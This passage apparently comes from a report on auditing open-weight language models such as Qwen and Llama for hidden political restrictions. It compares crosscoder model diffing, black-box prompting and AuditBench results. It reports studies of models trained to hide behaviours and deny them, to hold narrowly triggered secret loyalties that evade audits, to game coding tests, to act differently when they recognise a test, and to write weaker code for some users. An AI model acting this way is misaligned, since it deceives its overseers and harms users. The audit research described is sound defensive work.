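A score of 5 means that the two effects had nothing in common. All the main features in the table scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap-year calculations. Both models can surely discuss hiking, so some of these scores may come from failed translations of the features. In one published example, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama describe an island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", probably because the translation had failed. The score can't distinguish a failed translation from a real difference between the models.

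A score of 5 is weak evidence about a single feature, but the scores still have some value for comparing methods. More of the DFC's exclusive features received a 5 than of the ordinary crosscoder's, while shared features scored almost the same under both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also asked about other countries, to check that the features were not about propaganda or national pride in general. Asked to describe Italy with the feature at strength 5 (five times its highest natural level), Llama described the United States and soon began repeating phrases about the world's most powerful military. The subtraction that made Qwen discuss 1989 was much weaker, at −1.5.

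### Did it work without a list?

The party-alignment feature is a poor example of an "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, although Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents it as one. Anthropic says the researchers compared Llama with Qwen because earlier work, the crawl by Rager and colleagues, had found that a DeepSeek model refused topics sensitive to the party.

Training the dictionary required no topic labels, but a list of concerns guided the choice of which features to study. Across the two models in the first comparison, 9,262 of the exclusive features were active and had descriptions that matched the texts activating them. That was too many for people to read, so Claude flagged 602 as potentially important. Its instructions listed categories of concern, including "Censorship or information filtering", but also allowed it to flag any other concerning pattern.

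The copyright feature is better evidence of discovery because the researchers had not expected it and copyright was not among the categories. It also matches the models' behavior, since GPT-OSS often refuses to reproduce protected text and the DeepSeek model readily tries. A crawler might have found this difference too, because GPT-OSS refuses openly. The method would be more valuable for finding restrictions that never produce a refusal, such as Qwen's steered answers, but so far there is no unexpected example of that kind.

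General harms (violence, hacking and sexual content) made up 63% of the flagged features in Qwen and 77% in Llama. Many had a near-duplicate in the other model, and both models refused similar requests, so these were probably false positives. The paper reports nine political features from this comparison, but only the five in the table had clear effects when steered. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening and following it with other tests.

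A control from research on how language changes over time could show how many flagged features to expect by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026) trains a second, "null" crosscoder with the same data and settings, and treats the real crosscoder as reliable only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null. The raw count would be uninformative with a DFC, but an auditor could use one to compare two copies of Llama and count how many of the resulting "exclusive" features Claude flags.

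### What changes when the training is repeated

The researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. One reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% but had different random starting points. All five had a party-alignment feature, and four had one for American exceptionalism. Narrower features appeared less consistently, with Chinese foreign lending in three runs, Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each, and Falun Gong, COVID-19 and the South China Sea in one each.

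Even the five-out-of-five result involves some judgement. The automatic description of the party-alignment feature concerns Chinese dissidents, Tibet and Tiananmen in one run, China and North Korea in another, and authoritarian governments generally in a third. These may be different features that the researchers reasonably put under one label.

An auditor who trained a single DFC could easily miss a narrow restriction. The counts are too small for the overlap between runs to show how many features remain unfound. The formula for two crawls gives an estimate of nine political features in Qwen from the first and second 5% runs. It gives six from the first and third, fewer than the seven that the three runs together found.

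### A feature that is present and one that is missing

Suppose Qwen has a feature that helps suppress a topic. An auditor can test this by subtracting the feature and asking the same question again. If the new answer contains details that are hard to guess and absent from the prompt, the model held suppressed knowledge.

A feature missing from one model doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the knowledge. Llama's reserved set included a feature for Native American history, and Qwen's did not. Qwen may know less about the subject, or it may represent the same knowledge through several other features. The dictionary may also have been too small to include the feature, or Qwen may represent the subject at a different layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a feature's exclusivity concerns how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept, so a party-alignment feature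 found only in Qwen doesn't mean that Llama knows nothing about the party's views. An auditor still has to question a model to find out whether it lacks a fact.

The training text also limits the search. The web pages came from FineWeb, a collection of English text, so features that matter mainly in Chinese conversations were probably harder to find. Several of the models described earlier are most restricted in Chinese.

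Neither kind of result shows whether a developer trained a feature deliberately or it formed from patterns in the data. Comparing a model with its own version from before post-training would help, because anything new must have appeared during post-training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with an improved crosscoder in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and found several refusal features that respond to different triggers. The DFC did poorly at this comparison in early experiments, often producing similar "exclusive" features for both versions.

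### Cheaper comparisons

For each pair of models, collecting the activations took three high-end graphics processors about a day, and training a crosscoder took one processor another day. Interpreting the features took about 500,000 requests to Claude. Comparing only the models' answers takes far less computing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences, had a model summarise each group, and tested the summaries on 500 new prompts.

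This simple procedure did about as well as a method that runs both models' answers through a third model with a sparse dictionary. It detected that one retrained model gave harmful advice, although that difference appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts. Neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in the answers. Kempf and colleagues did not test the simple procedure against a DFC.

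Political restrictions usually show in a model's answers if someone asks the right question. But 1,000 ordinary prompts, like random Wikipedia articles, may include none on a restricted subject, and a single example wouldn't be enough to form a group. The auditor could add prompts on sensitive subjects, but would then need a topic list again. Model diffing has an advantage here because it only requires running existing text through the models, so researchers can cover 100 million tokens without generating any answers.

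Two other methods compare a model with its earlier version and need no dictionary. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both versions on the same text and counts which tokens the later version favours more than the earlier one. One variant found relevant tokens for many of 52 hidden biases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures the change in activations over the first few tokens of random text. Adding that change to the model's activations makes it write text resembling its retraining data.

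Both could be useful first checks on Qwen3-8B, since Alibaba has also published the version from before post-training. The second works best when the extra training covered one narrow subject. But post-training for a general chatbot covers thousands of subjects, and the effect of a few hundred examples about Chinese politics might be too small to detect among the rest.

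## What does access to the weights add, and where do both kinds of audit fail?

An auditor who downloads a model can run it and look inside it. Running it is a large advantage even if the auditor reads only the answers, because the provider's filter is gone, the version cannot change between tests, and the auditor can prefill responses and ask as many questions as the hardware allows. This is still a black-box audit, since it uses only inputs and outputs. How much the activations add is harder to determine.

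The auditor of an open-weight model still lacks the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the code that processed it as part of white-box access, so by that standard almost nobody outside Alibaba has white-box access to Qwen. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues instead define white-box access as full access to the weights and activations, including the ability to train the model further. They call access to data, code, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. By their definitions, an open-weight release gives auditors full white-box access but usually little outside-the-box access.

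### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Claim | Inputs and outputs | Weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour exists | Repeated failures on published prompts establish it. Finding none does not rule it out | Can suggest which prompts to try, but a feature or direction is not itself a behaviour |
| It is specific to the topic | Good matched pairs and reference models can establish it | Weak evidence, since models that discuss a topic freely also represent it |
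| It is in the weights | Running the downloaded copy without a filter establishes it | Can show which layers are involved |
| The model holds the missing knowledge | A correct detail that is hard to guess is strong evidence. Failure to produce one is weak evidence of absence | Steering or further training may bring out more facts. Probes alone may detect only familiarity |
| An internal component causes it | Cannot establish it | Removing or adding the component can establish it, if controls have less effect |
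| Somebody intended it | Cannot establish it | Cannot establish it |

The auditor needs activations only for the claim about an internal component. Testing that claim still requires checking whether the model's answers change, so the auditor also needs good behavioural measurements.

Hirundo's work on Qwen3-Coder shows how easy it is to overstate a causal claim. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports that three security gaps between clients disappeared after Hirundo removed what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. This is some evidence that the alignment caused the gaps. But Hirundo had picked the task with the clearest gap, so some of the improvement might have appeared in a new test even without the change. Testing the original and modified models on new tasks would show how much of the improvement came from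 the change.

### The case for reading only the answers

Users encounter a model's answers, so a restriction that never affects an answer does them no harm. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because an auditor can attribute an output to the system with certainty, while other evidence is less conclusive. A black-box test also works on any model, whatever its design, and takes less work to repeat than a crosscoder, which has to be trained again for each pair of models. Cen and Alur accept that outputs don't reveal developers' intentions and that some audits need more access.

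Prompting can also match internal methods at recovering suppressed knowledge. In tests by Casademunt and colleagues, plain text completion recovered about as many facts from Qwen3-32B as steering its activations or removing its refusal direction did.

### The case for looking inside

When Casper and colleagues made their case in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could usually do little more than send queries. They argued that the number of possible inputs is far too large to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Two of their other arguments matter especially for restricted topics:

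- **Separating the parts.** Queries to a service do not allow an auditor to study a filter apart from the model. A downloaded copy solves this problem without anyone examining an activation.
- **Dormant abilities.** Further training can reveal knowledge that prompts do not. The smaller Qwen model in the tests by Casademunt and colleagues supports this, since further training on honesty brought out more facts than any prompting method.

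They also argue that internal evidence can help show that a problem is absent. Their example is a model suspected of flattering its users' political views. If a classifier could not tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. This argument is good for traits that a model has no need to represent, but it rarely helps with restricted topics, because even models that freely discuss political subjects represent them internally, as Frank's probes showed.

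Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, put activations to a more practical use, testing models for bias. Suppose a bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants. A black-box test would change "he" to "she" in an application and compare the ratings. Their method removes the gendered words, then moves the model's activations along a direction for gender and records how the rating changes. In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring and medical diagnosis, they found that the models relied substantially on protected characteristics, even where the standard black-box test suggested little or no bias.

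The researchers used a different black-box test to confirm that the bias was real. This supports their internal method, but it also means that better prompts could have found the problem. Such a method may therefore be most useful for showing auditors where their prompts are inadequate. An auditor of restricted topics could try it by giving the model a request that names no country and steering its activations along a direction for China. If the model began to refuse, the auditor would look for ordinary prompts with the same effect, since steering can produce activations that no real prompt would.

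### Audits with a known answer

To compare the two kinds of access fairly, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how the successful teams would have done without the training data, which someone auditing Qwen doesn't have.

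Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to admit it.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. The agent could always converse with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

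| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
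| Five internal tools, average | White-box | about 35% |
| Steering towards honesty (one of the five) | White-box | 22.3% |

The 35% for internal tools follows from the paper's figures for the four kinds of training. The four internal tools other than honesty steering average about 38%, slightly better than no tool.

The best tools in AuditBench were all black-box, but they need control over the exact text the model receives, which ordinary chat services don't offer and anyone with the weights has. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that having the weights helps, but much weaker evidence that inspecting activations does.

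The comparison was somewhat unfair to internal methods. Three of the five tools took their activations from 50 general questions. A feature for a particular subject usually activates only when that subject comes up, so these tools could easily miss a narrow behaviour. None of the five compared the model with the original Llama, although such comparison, called model diffing, is one of the main uses of internal access.

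Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

### Why good tools did not always help

A tool that reveals useful evidence when tested on its own may not help an investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. One reason they give is that the agent often ignored its tool. When the tool was text completion without automatic prompts, the agent never used it in two thirds of runs. Tools also distracted the agent. For example, honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

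The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse dictionary revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

In other cases an internal tool made a large difference. Without a tool, the agent identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse dictionary, whose features for regulation and governance helped it choose questions, and in 15 of 16 with prefilling and automatic prompts. A more capable investigator would probably use all the tools better. Haiku 4.5 is far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may already be smaller.

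### Do implanted behaviours resemble real restrictions?

These success rates are not estimates of how often auditors would find a political restriction. The AuditBench models are in some ways harder to audit, because they were trained to deny their behaviour, whereas many released models refuse openly and some will list their forbidden topics. The agent also had no equivalent of the censorship records that help auditors of Chinese models.

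They are easier in other ways. Researchers gave each one a single behaviour through a small amount of extra training, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than broad post-training does. Tulu-3, the model used to check the crawler, is more realistic in this respect because its restrictions came from ordinary post-training.

The AuditBench behaviour most like a topic restriction is withholding information when a user might harm animals. The agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs without any extra tool. This suggests that ordinary questions are enough to find a restriction that affects many conversations, but the result doesn't extend to restrictions that apply only under narrow conditions.

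### Triggers that nobody tests

Suppose a restriction needs a condition that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts, and then takes effect 70% of the time. The chance that 10,000 random prompts never reveal it is

(1 − 0.7/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.50.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to favour one politician in harmful ways, but only with certain users. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of those with other kinds of user.

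The researchers then tried five black-box techniques. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, none of the 450 responses from each model revealed the behaviour, even if the auditor knew which users triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician, each technique's success rate was only between 0% and 17%.

Most methods that look inside a model also rely on text that contains the trigger, so access to the weights does not solve this problem by itself. Comparing the model with an earlier version is a possible exception, since extra training can change activations even on unrelated text. A monitor given samples of the training data identified planted examples, but auditors of open-weight models seldom have that data.

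### Long conversations and agent tasks

Most audits ask a single question and score the answer, so they miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. One AuditBench behaviour is agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could read Petri's longer conversations. Overall, though, the agent did worse with Petri than with no tool, so longer conversations should supplement short questions rather than replace them.

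Restrictions can also interrupt tasks that are only indirectly political. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a log of an AI agent summarising research by Rager and colleagues on DeepSeek's forbidden topics. The summary breaks off mid-sentence. A line in Chinese follows, saying that the question can't be answered for now and suggesting another topic, and then the message "An unknown error occurred". The abrupt switch looks like a filter, but the log doesn't show whether the service or the weights caused it.

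A model may complete such a task but do it badly. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, the result had severe security flaws every time. In one version, anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. The flaws in a similar application for a football fan club were much less serious. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. Ozerov's results also support this advice, since Chinese models were typically less restricted inside coding software than in conversation.

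### Tests that the model or its developer recognises

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers have deliberately built models that do this, and in Ozerov's audit some models reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Prompts that read like ordinary requests reduce the problem, but a model that could always recognise a test would pass every audit. Recording activations doesn't avoid this, because the activations come from the same test prompts.

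Developers can recognise tests too. Pan and Xu's 145 questions are public, so a company could train a model to answer those questions and leave the rest of a restriction in place. A good score on an old public list is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on new questions.

### Internal evidence that only looks relevant

Internal methods always produce something, such as a list of features or a direction, and it is easy to build a plausible explanation around it. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested this with a small language model that wrote audit reports on 60 passages about AI policy. Some reports could draw on evidence from inside another model. In a control condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage.

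Each report cited about ten pieces of evidence, whether or not it was the right evidence. In the control condition, reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The model could read the passage itself, so its conclusions were often right even though the evidence it cited was irrelevant. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

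A stronger model or a human auditor might do better, and interpreting a policy is a different task from finding a restriction. But Yoo's control is easy to copy. An auditor can give a colleague features from an unrelated topic without saying so, and see whether the colleague finds them just as convincing.

### When a conclusion expires

A finding about one file of weights may not apply to the next release, to the same file with a different prompt format, or to a rounded copy. Refusals returned, for example, in the 8-bit version of R1-1776. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often result from many stages of modification and redistribution, so a company may be using a descendant of the model that an auditor tested.

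*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reports state in advance what would make their findings obsolete, such as further training, a change to other parts of the system or a new use.

### What an audit report should disclose

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025. Thirteen had no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and none described them fully. Seventeen had no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The reports were much better at describing what the evaluators had tested and how.

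For an audit of restricted topics, others need at least the following to check the result:

- **The model.** The exact version, its numerical precision and a checksum (a short code that identifies a file), along with the prompt format, system prompt, sampling settings and dates. For a hosted model, the report should name the provider and the route to it.
- **The access.** Whether the auditor had outputs, activations, an earlier version of the model or any training data.
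- **The prompts.** Where they came from, how many the auditor discarded and why, and which other tasks or topics the auditor tried before choosing the published ones.
- **The responses.** The complete raw text, with errors and blocked requests kept separate from refusals.
- **The scoring.** The reference facts or reference models, the judge model and its instructions, and its error rates on answers that people labelled.
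- **The statistics.** The number of independent topics, confidence intervals and the underlying rates. Luria's "19% more likely" is the 11-point gap described earlier, but a reader who sees only the first figure cannot recover the underlying rates.
- **The internal tests.** How the auditor chose the layer and strength, what the control directions did, and whether the model's answers changed.
- **The auditor.** Who paid for the work and what they sell. Hirundo and Interpretic, for example, both publish modified Qwen models, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no response from the Qwen team to their results by 1 November.
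- **The expiry conditions.** Which changes to the model or its use would require a new audit.

Publishing every prompt makes an audit easy to repeat, but it also lets developers train their models on those prompts. The auditor can instead publish most of the prompts and withhold a random share for independent reviewers. If a later version does much better on the published prompts than on the withheld ones, the developer has probably trained on the published ones, and the restriction may still be there.
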